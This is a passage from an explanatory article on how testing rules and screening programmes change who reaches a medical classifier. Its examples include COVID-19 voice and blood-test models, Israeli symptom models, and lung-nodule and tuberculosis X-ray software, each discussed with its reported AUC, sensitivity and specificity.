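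### How the British rules changed

In early 2020 Britain had too few laboratories to test everyone who might have the virus. The shortage had halted widespread community testing by March and left policymakers knowing little about how the virus spread or what symptoms it caused, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). Griffith and colleagues note that until the end of April, tests went mostly to people ill enough to need medical attention.

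The Department of Health and Social Care's *Further expansion of access to coronavirus testing helps protect the most vulnerable* (28 April 2020) extended testing in England to symptomatic people aged 65 and over, symptomatic members of their households, and symptomatic workers who could not work from home. Health and care staff and care home residents began to get tests even if they had no symptoms. On 18 May, the UK government's *Everyone in the United Kingdom with symptoms now eligible for coronavirus tests* opened testing to anyone with a new continuous cough, a high temperature or a change in smell or taste.

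For almost another year, people without symptoms could get a test only if they were at high risk or had to leave home for work, according to Cook (2021), in *Twice-weekly Covid tests for all in England to stop outbreaks*. The UK government's *New campaign urges public to get tested twice a week* announced free rapid tests for everyone in England from 9 April 2021. Lawless (2022), in *England ends free virus tests under 'living with COVID' plan*, reports that the government handed out more than 1.7 billion kits in about a year, then stopped providing them free to most people while infections were at record levels. The UK government's *Changes to COVID-19 testing in England from 1 April* lists those who kept free tests in 2022, including hospital patients, people eligible for antiviral drugs, and health and care staff. Free rapid tests for managing outbreaks in high-risk settings ended in April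 2024, according to Wandsworth Council's *COVID-19 testing*.

The effect on each class follows from the rules:

| Change | Infected people | Uninfected people |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020: mostly the seriously ill | Mild and symptomless cases drop out | Those left are mostly ill with something else |
| 28 April 2020: some groups with symptoms, plus care staff and residents | Milder cases enter from these groups, with some symptomless ones | People with other coughs and fevers enter, with some healthy staff and residents |
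| 18 May 2020: anyone with a listed symptom | Mild cases of all ages enter, if they have a listed symptom | Anyone whose cold or flu causes a listed symptom can enter |
| 9 April 2021: everyone in England | Symptomless cases enter | Healthy people enter in very large numbers |
| 1 April 2022: free tests for a few groups | Most mild and symptomless cases drop out | Most healthy people drop out; patients and staff remain |
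| 1 April 2024: fewer groups still | Cases found by rapid tests in outbreaks drop out | Their uninfected neighbours drop out with them |

The table does not show that, from April 2021, England ran two kinds of test side by side. People without symptoms took rapid tests at home, while people with symptoms booked a PCR test, in which a laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material. Anyone with a positive rapid test was supposed to order a PCR test to confirm it. So a classifier attached to the rapid tests would have received many healthy people, but one attached to the PCR service would not. Infected people without symptoms reached the PCR service through their positive rapid tests. Few uninfected people did so, since the UK government reported fewer than one false positive per 1,000 rapid tests. Among people without symptoms, selection for PCR testing therefore came close to selection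 on infection itself, the class the classifier predicts. Contacts of known cases were an exception, because they could have a PCR test whether or not they felt ill.

Official rules also determine only who *may* take a test. According to an article in The Conversation from when free testing ended, only 18% to 33% of people in the UK with COVID-19 symptoms had reported getting a test, and men, older adults and some ethnic minorities were much less likely to do so. Such habits also affect who gets tested, and they can change without any announcement.

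### Recordings of the voice

Coppock and colleagues collected their recordings between March 2021 and March 2022, almost exactly the period of open rapid testing. Most of their infected participants still had symptoms, because the study recruited people who had taken PCR tests. It invited volunteers from NHS Test and Trace, the national, mostly symptom-driven testing service, and from REACT, a survey that repeatedly tested random samples of people from England's register of NHS patients. The volunteers read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times and coughed on request. The final dataset had 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had a positive PCR test.

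REACT supplied proportionately more of the uninfected participants than Test and Trace did. In the combined data, 96% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. For the general population, Coppock and colleagues assume 65% and 20%, the figures used in the worked example. The uninfected participants were therefore fairly typical, but the infected ones were much more likely to have symptoms than infected people in general. A classifier could do very well on these data just by hearing whether someone was unwell. This is a milder form of the problem with the start-up's blood test. Under the cough rule, by contrast, everyone coughs, so detecting a cough doesn't help a classifier.

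The researchers report a correlation of 0.66 between symptoms and infection under symptom-based enrolment, against 0.15 in an illustrative general population. Part of that gap comes from prevalence, which was 34.7% in the study and 2% in the illustration. If we raise the illustration's prevalence to 34.7% but still assume that 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the correlation rises to about 0.45. AUC makes a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on prevalence. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms has an AUC of 0.85 in the study's data and 0.73 in the illustrative population.

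The best audio model, a neural network pre-trained on about two million other sound clips, reached an AUC of 0.846 when the researchers randomly split participants into training and test sets. The yes-or-no question achieves almost exactly the same AUC. The model's AUC fell to 0.619 when they compared infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms, age and gender.

Those two figures come from models with different training data, but the study also tested one version of the model on three sets of participants. It scored 0.800 on a test set designed to be hard, with regions, ethnic groups and first languages that the training data lacked. It scored 0.818 on people who joined after 29 November 2021, a period that included the Omicron wave, and 0.619 on the matched participants. Performance did not visibly decline after several months and a new variant, while recruitment worked in much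 the same way. Removing the difference in symptoms reduced the model's margin over chance by 60% compared with the hard test set.

### What the matched test measures

To build the matched test set, the researchers took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each combination of recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items about symptoms and asthma. This left 907 people in each class, 93% of whom had symptoms. In this group, asking about symptoms predicts infection no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), so a classifier that does better must be using something else. Matching therefore tests whether the voice carries a sign of COVID-19 beyond what people could report. It seems to carry little, perhaps less than the AUC of 0.619 suggests. Coppock and colleagues suspect that unreported symptoms or the recording environment account for part of the remaining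 performance above chance, although their checks were inconclusive. Training the model on matched people raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.635.

A deployer, however, needs to know how well the program would do with the people who actually come. No test centre has visitors like the matched participants, because matching selects people by infection status and symptoms together, which no health service would do. In most places infected people are more often ill than uninfected people, and a classifier can legitimately use that difference. As forecasts for open testing, 0.619 is therefore too pessimistic and 0.846 too optimistic. The 0.619 figure is probably a little low even for a centre that admits only people with symptoms, since infected visitors there may have different combinations of symptoms from uninfected ones.

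For the deployer's question, the researchers drew a new test set from their data to resemble the general population. They gave symptoms to 65% of the infected group and to 10%, 20% or 30% of the uninfected group, with equal age distributions and equal numbers of men and women. They then compared the audio model with a questionnaire model that used symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking. With symptoms in 20% of the uninfected, the results were:

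| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio alone | 0.733 |
| Questionnaire alone | 0.757 |
| Questionnaire and audio | 0.787 |

A recording alone performed slightly worse than a short questionnaire. Adding the recording to the questionnaire improved the AUC by 0.03, a statistically significant gain but of doubtful practical use. When the researchers assigned values to infections prevented and to needless isolation, the combined model was better than the questionnaire for some values and worse for others. On another group's dataset, the questionnaire outperformed the recording by a wider margin, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.68.

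All the models became less useful as the share of uninfected people with symptoms rose from 10% to 30%. A bad season for colds could presumably cause such a rise even if testing rules stayed the same.

A weakness of the simulation is that about 900 infected people without symptoms, 1.3% of the dataset, have to represent every symptomless case in the country. All of them had taken a PCR test for some reason and then volunteered. If they sound different from the symptomless people who would come under open testing, sampling them more often does not correct the difference. Still, the old cough rule would have supplied no symptomless cases.

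The problem was widespread in this field. By July 2022 Coppock and colleagues had found 93 papers reporting that audio could detect COVID-19, 44 of them with performance scores above 0.90. In the outside dataset just mentioned, 84% of the infected participants and 49% of the uninfected had symptoms. Scores from data like these mostly can't be compared with one another, let alone applied to open testing, unless the papers also report the symptoms of each class.

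### Blood tests in an Austrian hospital

Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, used routine blood tests from a university hospital in Linz to predict PCR test results. Their 2020 data included 9,014 cases with a PCR test within 48 hours of the blood test, of which 1,037 were positive. To give the models as wide a variety of uninfected blood samples as possible, they added 70,870 cases from 2019, before the virus reached Austria, and counted them all as negative.

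They then tested several kinds of model in three ways. The AUCs here are for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Test patients | Prevalence in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all patients, 2019 included | 1.2% | 0.965 |
| Random sample of patients with a PCR test in 2020 | 8.2% | 0.914 |
| Patients of November and December 2020, with training on earlier data only | 31.6% | 0.796 |

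Prevalence rises steeply down the table, but by itself it cannot explain the fall in AUC.

Leaving the 2019 patients out of the test changed only the uninfected class. The infected patients were random samples of the same group both times, so the drop from 0.965 to 0.914 must come almost entirely from uninfected patients who were harder to distinguish from infected ones. Roland and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is how the hospital's patients were selected for testing. Doctors had ordered PCR tests for patients they already suspected of having COVID-19, and patients with typical symptoms may have similar blood values whether or not they have the virus.

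The models could also have relied on whether the patient had been admitted to the hospital and which of the 100 blood values staff had measured, since both were among their inputs. Inpatients made up 60% of the 2019 cases but 88% of both the infected cases and the 2020 group as a whole. Admission therefore helped distinguish infected patients from 2019 patients, but not from other 2020 patients. The choice of blood tests may have had a similar effect, since doctors who suspect COVID-19 probably order a particular set.

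The drop doesn't measure selection alone, however. Nobody had suspected the 2019 patients of having COVID-19, and they also came in a different year from the tested 2020 patients. Data from 2020 patients who had no PCR test would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers discarded those samples because they had no diagnosis for them.

The larger drop, from 0.914 to 0.796, is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues attribute it to changes over time and mention several that could matter in a pandemic, including new variants, the season, and different PCR technology or thresholds, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. The hospital's reasons for testing people may also have changed. Even if nothing in the hospital had changed, the model would probably have done worse because it had far fewer infected cases to train on. Only 291 came before November, which left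 about 230 for training after the researchers set some aside for tuning, compared with about 620 in the random split of 2020 patients.

The paper gives a p-value of 0.016 for each drop. This is the one-in-64 chance that all six kinds of model would get worse if each were as likely to get better as worse. But all six had the same training patients and the same test patients, so their results are closer to one experiment than to six. The size of the drops is better evidence than the p-value.

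### Eight questions in Israel

A classifier that predicts from symptoms is especially exposed to changes in testing rules based on symptoms. Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron (2021), in *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms*, used records that Israel's Ministry of Health had published for everyone in the country who took a PCR test. Their model has eight inputs: sex, whether the person is 60 or over, contact with a known case, cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath and headache. They trained it on 51,831 people from the last ten days of March 2020 and tested it on 47,401 from the first week of April. The AUC was 0.90, and at one threshold sensitivity was 86% and specificity was 79%.

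The paper proposes using the model to screen the general population and decide whom to test first, anywhere in the world. To support this, it argues that there was no apparent referral bias, because all but a small minority of the people tested had an indication for testing. The ministry's criteria at the time covered the presence and severity of symptoms, possible exposure to a known case, certain geographical areas, and the risk of complications.

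Requiring an indication for testing is itself a selection rule, so the fact that everyone tested had one is not evidence that the data were unselected. The rule excluded people without an indication, who are most of the general population. Testing the model on the following week's data, collected under much the same criteria, could not reveal this. Still, a national criterion leaves less to the judgement of individual doctors than ordinary referral does, and the data cover a whole country instead of one hospital.

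If the ministry had selected people on the eight answers alone, it would have caused covariate shift and the damage would have been limited. But severity, place of residence and medical risk are not among the eight questions. Someone who answered no to all the questions about symptoms and contact would be in the data only if she had another reason for a test, such as living in an area with an outbreak. Her chance of infection may well be higher than that of someone who gives the same answers but has no such reason.

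Only 15% of those tested had a recorded cough, 8% a fever and 6% a known contact, and the other three symptoms were rarer still. Even if nobody had more than one of these, at least two-thirds of those tested had none of the five symptoms and no contact on record. Either something outside the model's inputs qualified these people for a test, or their symptoms were not recorded.

Opening testing to everyone would also limit the model's sensitivity in a way that no adjustment could fix, because an infected person with no symptoms and no known contact gives the same answers as a healthy person of the same sex and age group. If a third of infected people have no symptoms, the model can't flag 86% of the infected at a useful specificity unless many of those without symptoms know of a contact.

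### Symptoms recorded after the result

The Israeli data have another fault, which Zoabi and colleagues acknowledge and which has nothing to do with who got a test. Health officials questioned people who had tested positive more thoroughly about their symptoms. The records look like this:

| Recorded symptom | Among infected | Among uninfected | Infected share of those with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
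| Cough | 48% | 12% | 27% |
| Fever | 45% | 5% | 46% |
| Sore throat | 14% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Shortness of breath | 10% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Headache | 21% | 0.07% | 96% |

Fewer than one in 1,000 uninfected people had a headache on record, which is not believable at any time of year. A recorded headache largely indicated that someone had already tested positive and answered more questions. No rule for choosing whom to test would exclude uninfected people with headaches so efficiently, so the error is in the inputs. It would disappear once the model was used before a test, as intended.

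Without the three symptoms most affected by biased reporting, the AUC was 0.862. This is somewhat reassuring, but cough and fever may have the same bias to a lesser degree. Zoabi and colleagues reply that those two symptoms are hard to miss. They also deleted some of the "no" answers at random and found that the model still worked well. However, random deletion does not reproduce the actual problem, in which the missing answers depended on the test result. The AUC of 0.90 is therefore distorted by at least two things, the biased symptom records and the selection of people for testing, and correcting the records would not fix the selection.

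### Symptom models in later and different data

A direct check would apply the same eight questions to people tested after testing had widened. The closest evidence comes from a new model developed in the same country. *A multi-layer model for the early detection of COVID-19* (Shmueli, Mansuri and colleagues, 2021) studied 140,682 members of an Israeli health organisation who took 264,516 PCR tests between February and October 2020. A model that used only information from the testing episode, such as symptoms, exposure and test location, had an AUC of 0.706. Its inputs included loss of taste and smell, which gave it an advantage over the eight questions. Adding medical history, social background and recent local infection rates raised the AUC to 0.816. Among people who reported no symptoms, the full model had an AUC of 0.728.

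The gap between 0.90 and 0.706 is large and in the direction we would expect from wider testing and more even recording. But it can't be confidently attributed to either, because the models, patients and months all differ. Shmueli and colleagues are more careful than Zoabi and colleagues about where their results apply. They warn against extending their results to the general population and recommend uses after someone has decided to get tested, such as choosing which samples to process first.

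When patients are selected for testing by a symptom, that symptom can stop being useful for predicting the result. French, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Creating symptom-based criteria for diagnostic testing*, analysed 1,125 confirmed cases and 4,750 people with negative tests from New Zealand's first wave, all of whom had symptoms. The official criteria required an acute respiratory infection with a symptom such as a cough, a sore throat or shortness of breath. A cough was about as common among the uninfected (72.4%) as among the infected (71.2%), so it gave a classifier almost no information. In the Israeli records, a cough was four times as common among the infected. Selection explains only part of this difference, because the state of the Israeli records and the exclusion of people without symptoms from the New Zealand analysis also contributed. Even so, neither figure should be treated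 as a fact about the disease alone, because both depend on who was tested.

French and colleagues also report that the criteria had a specificity below 10%. The figure is low largely because they calculated it among people who had presented with symptoms and been sent for a test, most of them because they met the criteria. This excluded the healthy people whom the criteria had correctly kept from being tested, so specificity in the whole population must have been far higher. Symptoms that played little part in the criteria, such as muscle pain, headache and weakness, separated the two classes better, perhaps partly because the rule had not already selected on them.

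### What else being tested was associated with

Griffith and colleagues found that early British testing selected people on many characteristics besides symptoms. They used UK Biobank, a long-running health study of volunteers, in which 1,410 of 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data in the spring of 2020. Of the 2,556 characteristics the researchers checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having had a test. These included frailty, medication, air pollution, income, diet and psychological measures. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic measure of ancestry.

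Early testing also selected people for serious symptoms, and so indirectly for infection. Collider bias could therefore have distorted the relation between infection and any of these characteristics. Griffith and colleagues could not tell which relations were distorted, because nobody knew how many untested people had been infected.

They also discuss an association that did change. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, those who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, even after adjustment for age, weight and illnesses such as diabetes. An earlier, smaller version of the data had given an odds ratio above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead looked mildly protective, though the evidence was too weak to establish any association. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation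 is that the two groups were selected differently. That is a good explanation, but the reversal may not be due to selection alone, because the outcome also changed from an infection inferred from symptoms to a positive test.

Ordinary amounts of selection can create effects of this size. Griffith and colleagues took a reported finding that smokers were less likely to have COVID-19, and assumed that smoking had no true effect on infection. They set the share of smokers at 27% in the population and 5% in the sample, and varied how strongly infection affected the chance of being in the sample. In 40% of the combinations they tried, smoking appeared to double or halve the odds of infection. A classifier trained on such data would use smoking to predict infection, with some success, as long as people were selected into the data in the same way.

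The share of positive results is just as sensitive to the rule, even with a perfect test. Brunner and Chia (2020), in *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions*, simulated an epidemic in which infected people with symptoms were ten times as likely as anyone else to get a test. The positive share then overstates prevalence in the population, and doing more tests does not help. Suppose that 1% of people are infected with symptoms and another 0.5% without. By their formula, the share of positive tests is

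$$\frac{10 \times 0.01 + 0.005}{10 \times 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.985} = 9.6\%,$$

against a true prevalence of 1.5%. If wider access halves the factor of ten to five, the share drops to 5.3%, and the epidemic appears to have shrunk by almost half in a week when nothing happened to it.

Brunner and Chia assume that symptoms do not make uninfected people more likely to be tested, which is unrealistic and exaggerates the bias. If 20% of the uninfected have similar symptoms and are also ten times as likely to come for a test, 3.7% of tests are positive instead of 9.6%. Here too, the result depends heavily on which uninfected people come for a test. In their simulations, fewer than 10,000 tests a day were enough to tell whether infections were rising or falling, but a real health service could rely on such a trend only while its testing rule stayed the same. They estimate that about 1,000 more tests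 a day on randomly chosen people would be enough to measure the bias.

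## New and widened screening programmes

England's offer of free rapid tests to everyone in April 2021 was a form of screening, because people could take part without symptoms. Programmes for cancer and tuberculosis also look for disease in people who feel well. They invite people by age, smoking history or where they live, whereas clinics see patients who come with complaints. If a health service moves a classifier from a clinic to such a programme, the people with the disease are at an earlier stage of it, and most of those without it have little or nothing wrong with them.

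Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why error rates then change. Suppose diabetes means a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L, and a test measures glucose with some error. Most of its mistakes are on people close to 7.0. In the general population, diabetics tend to be just above the limit and everyone else well below it, so sensitivity is low and specificity high. Patients whom doctors already suspect of having diabetes tend to have higher glucose, whether or not they have the disease. More of the diabetics are far above the limit and more of the others just below it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. In their simulations, both figures varied by about 30% as prevalence changed. The variation came from differences in severity, which tends to rise with prevalence, rather than from prevalence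 itself.

### Disease found before it causes symptoms

*Lead time* is the interval between the day screening finds a disease and the day symptoms would have sent the person to a doctor. If a scan shows a tumour three years before it would have made a man cough, he is a positive case on both dates, but at the time of the scan the tumour is smaller and he has probably lost no weight.

Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2025) tested three programs on 483 people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.91 for tuberculosis already present at screening, but only 0.60 to 0.65 for tuberculosis that appeared later. Some people in the later group may have had no disease on the day of the X-ray, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of early disease on accuracy. Even when disease is present, the X-ray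 can look normal, as it did for 17.5% of a Canadian group with confirmed but symptomless lung tuberculosis cited in *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

### Slow disease and later rounds

Screening also finds a different mix of diseases, because a slow tumour stays visible and silent for longer than a fast one. The number waiting to be found at a first round is roughly

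$$\text{new cases per year} \times \text{years visible without symptoms}.$$

In a hypothetical screening programme, 10,000 people accept a yearly scan. Each year 10 of them develop a slow tumour, which is visible for four years before it causes symptoms, and 20 develop a fast one, which is visible for six months. Radiologists read every scan, miss nothing visible and send everyone with a tumour for treatment. Under these assumptions, from the second round onwards they find only tumours that have appeared since the previous scan.

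| | Clinic, one year without screening | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Fast tumours | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow share | 33% | 80% | 50% |
| Tumours visible for over a year | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Another 10 fast tumours appear and cause symptoms between two scans, so they never reach the programme.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumours that have been visible for over a year and 60% of newer ones. Its sensitivity is 78% in the first round (39 of 50) and 60% in the third (12 of 20). The programme sends the same people the same invitation each time, but the earlier rounds change which cases reach the third because they removed everyone whose tumour was already visible. In practice, radiologists miss some tumours, so a third round would also include a few old ones that are hard to see.

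The mix of slow and fast disease matters less if the classifier is about equally good at both. Small-cell lung cancer progresses faster than other types. *No winners* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sybil, a deep-learning model that reads a whole chest CT scan, had an AUC of 0.73 for small-cell cancers and 0.90 for other lung cancers among participants in a large American screening trial. Small-cell cancers made up about 13% of the cancers in those two groups. Even if that share doubled, Sybil's overall AUC would fall by only about 0.02. A change in how early the programme finds tumours could easily matter more for this model.

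González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, studied 3,903 lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan, in 1,159 long-term heavy smokers. The smokers were in a German trial that offered five yearly scans. Of the malignant nodules, 32 were first seen in the first round and 31 in the four later rounds combined, or about eight per later round.

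| | Benign, first round | Benign, later rounds | Malignant, first round | Malignant, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 2,851 | 989 | 32 | 31 |
| Median diameter | 4.3 mm | 5.9 mm | 10.6 mm | 11.6 mm |
| Spiky border | 2.8% | 11.5% | 40.6% | 32.3% |

Benign nodules looked more like malignant ones in later screening rounds, while the malignant nodules changed little. In the first round, a spiky border was about 15 times as common among malignant nodules as among benign ones. In later rounds it was only about three times as common, almost entirely because spiky borders became more common among benign nodules. Part of this change may be unrelated to screening rounds, because the trial replaced its scanner in early 2010 and radiologists could not classify the border of many nodules.

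In lung screening, the share of nodules that were malignant rose from 1.1% to 3.0% after the first round, even though each later round found fewer cancers. A classifier that assesses only new nodules no longer receives the old benign ones, which vastly outnumbered the cancers in the first round. *Lung Cancer Screening and Interception* reports that 25–50% of participants in lung screening trials have nodules at the start, while 3–13% develop new ones later. Cancer prevalence can therefore fall among people and rise among nodules in the same programme, so a deployer has to know whether the classifier assesses people or nodules.

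González Maldonado and colleagues fitted their own model to nodules from all rounds. Its AUC was 0.90 for first-round nodules and 0.81 for later ones, though with so few cancers the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.90. They tested eight published models, and none gave accurate probabilities for nodules from later rounds. In a commentary quoted in AuntMinnie's *CT lung screening risk models optimize nodule management*, Heuvelmans and Oudkerk conclude that new nodules need separate management and separate risk models.

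### Who accepts the invitation

The classifier receives cases only from people who accept a screening invitation. The probability of selection is therefore the chance that a person is invited multiplied by the chance that an invited person accepts, and a programme's written criteria determine only the first. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions healthy-user bias, in which people who look after their health are over-represented in medical data. Acceptance can also change when a programme moves its screening tents, changes its opening hours or sends reminders.

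*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people in a Ugandan tuberculosis programme that recruited near health centres, in markets and at transport hubs, whether or not people had symptoms. Software called qXR scored each X-ray from 0 to 1. About 26% of people aged 40 and over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of younger people, although the programme found tuberculosis in 0.8% of the older group and 0.7% of the younger. Sung and colleagues think this is probably because older people more often have other lung conditions, including traces of past tuberculosis.

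People aged 40 and over made up 47% of those screened. If that share rose to 70% and nothing changed within either age group, the flag rate at a threshold of 0.1 would rise from 16.9% to 20.9%. With the study's sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 83.6%, the confusion-matrix estimate goes from 0.7% to

$$\frac{0.209 - 0.164}{0.899 - 0.164} = 6.1\%,$$

while the true prevalence stays below 1%. When nearly everyone is healthy, a small change in which healthy people come can overwhelm any signal from the sick ones. Separate rates for each age group would avoid this particular error, because the programme recorded age.

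### Lung cancer models in screening and in the clinic

González Maldonado and colleagues tested three models developed on clinic patients at the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and a Peking University hospital. Those patients had a high chance of cancer and mostly larger nodules. In the first round of German screening, the models still ranked nodules fairly well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89, but their predicted probabilities of cancer were far too high. The VA model predicted that 22.8% of the nodules were malignant, but only 1.1% were.

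Lower prevalence alone cannot explain this. Under label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of cancer by the same factor for every nodule, whatever its size. Here are the factors by which the VA model overstated the odds:

| Nodule diameter | Malignant | VA model's prediction | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 0.05% | 20.7% | about 475 |
| 5 to under 8 mm | 0.7% | 23.6% | 44 |
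| 8 to 10 mm | 6.4% | 29.7% | 6 |
| Over 10 mm | 21.2% | 48.9% | 4 |

The top row is based on a single malignant nodule, but the other rows show the same pattern. A deployer who corrected the model for lower prevalence would still get the wrong probabilities for small nodules, which made up most of the nodules the programme found. The clinics' data contained few small nodules, so the model had to extrapolate to them.

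Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, of eight models across nine groups of patients. The groups included screening participants, people whose nodules doctors found by chance on a scan for something else, and people whose nodules looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. The table gives AUCs for Sybil and for two formulas that use age, nodule size and similar facts. The Brock formula comes from a Canadian screening trial and the Mayo formula from a clinic.

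| Patients | With cancer | Sybil | Brock | Mayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial screening participants with nodules | 16% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Screening at hospital A | 3% | 0.78 | not tested | not tested |
| Chance findings, hospital A and its VA partner | 65% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Chance findings, hospital B | 41% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Chance findings, hospital C | 50% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
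| Chance findings, 12 centres | 49% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Biopsied nodules, hospital A | 62% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

At hospital A, Sybil's AUC falls from 0.78 in screening to 0.70 for chance findings and 0.62 for biopsied nodules. One would expect this order because doctors do not biopsy nodules that look harmless, and the benign ones they do biopsy look much like cancers. The evidence is weaker than the published interval suggests. Li and colleagues report about 0.01 either side of the 0.78, but the screening group included only 24 people with cancer, and a standard approximation gives about 0.11 either side. The three groups also came from different years.

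The widest differences are among the chance findings, where Sybil's AUC ranges from 0.61 to 0.89. At the 12 centres, researchers had matched people with and without cancer on nodule size. This removed one of the best clues, as matching on symptoms did in the study of voice recordings, and probably explains much of the poor result there. The label "chance finding" is therefore too broad to predict performance, and a deployer would need to know how each hospital chose its patients. The published version, *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (Li et al., 2025), concludes that the eight models did not generalise well beyond the settings and sites of their training data.

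*Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a pooled analysis of many studies, fits the spectrum effect better. It reports a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 84% for nodules found by screening, compared with 90% and 70% for nodules found by chance. Usher-Smith and colleagues would predict this lower sensitivity and higher specificity in screening. However, the intervals for the two sensitivities overlap almost completely, so the difference in specificity is more convincing.

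### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Health services use X-ray software in clinics, to decide which patients with symptoms need a sputum test, and in communities, to screen people, most of whom feel well. In a 2025 guideline, the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends that software may replace human readers for both purposes in people aged 15 and over.

Screening only people with symptoms would exclude many people with tuberculosis. Wang and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of community surveys in which 27.7% of adults with lung tuberculosis reported no symptoms and 62.5% had no cough. In *National Active Case-Finding Program for Tuberculosis in Prisons, Peru, 2024*, 462 of the 1,089 people with confirmed tuberculosis (42%) had no symptoms. The share who report no symptoms depends on whether they are asked before or after diagnosis. In a Vietnamese study that Wang and colleagues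 describe, 64.8% of people with tuberculosis reported no respiratory symptoms before diagnosis, but only 17.8% still reported none after learning the result.

*Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024) tested version 7 of the program CAD4TB on 1,392 patients with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* evaluated version 6 on 61,848 X-rays from a Kenyan national survey. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) studied version 7 in South African community screening. Wang and colleagues summarise its results.

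| People | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients, Lesotho and South Africa | CAD4TB 7 | 90% | 68% |
| Community, Kenya | CAD4TB 6 | 95% | 83% |
| Community, Uganda | qXR 3.2 | 90% | 84% |
| Community, South Africa | CAD4TB 7 | 90% | 45% |

The Kenyan and Ugandan figures fit the idea that tuberculosis is easier to rule out in healthy members of the public than in clinic patients who have another illness. Scarring from earlier tuberculosis is one reason. In the clinic study, specificity was 47% among patients who had had tuberculosis before and 75% among the others. People with earlier tuberculosis made up 24% of the clinic patients but only 1.4% of the people screened in Uganda. If that share were 1.4% in the clinic too, specificity there would rise from 68% to about 75%.

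By contrast, specificity in the South African community result was lower than the 77% found among South African patients in the clinic study, at almost the same sensitivity. This comparison is closer because the software version is the same. Milder disease could explain part of the gap. If people with tuberculosis have fainter signs, the programme must lower its threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%, and it then flags more healthy people. Scott and colleagues' AUC supports this, at 0.79 for people without symptoms and 0.85 for people with them. But theirs was a case-control study, so its specificity depends on how the researchers chose the people without tuberculosis and can't be taken as the specificity of a whole programme.

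The Ugandan sensitivity is also less certain than it looks, because 83% of participants scored too low to be tested. Staff asked for sputum only from people who scored above the current threshold, which they lowered in steps to 0.1. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1, or about 44, would have tested positive, compared with the 382 whom the programme found. If the true share was 0.3%, which is the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.83, while specificity hardly changes.

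WHO's reviewers could not pool accuracy estimates across programmes or evaluations because of this variation, according to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. Sung and colleagues report that WHO recommends each programme find a threshold suited to its own population and setting. A toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps programmes do this. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler procedure for a project in Manila, described in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*.

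Local calibration is sensible, but it ties the threshold to the people who attended during calibration. In Uganda, a 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. If more older women start to attend, a single threshold set for the earlier mix will send too many healthy people for tests. Separate thresholds by age and sex would account for such a change, although in the study they raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. If the AUC falls, a new threshold cannot restore it. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, found that population-specific thresholds reduced the variation between countries and subgroups of people with a cough, except among people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people who had previously had tuberculosis.

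### Widening the eligibility criteria

In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for lung cancer screening from 55 to 50 and the required smoking history from 30 pack-years to 20. A pack-year is a packet a day for a year. Such a change affects cases with cancer differently from cases without it.

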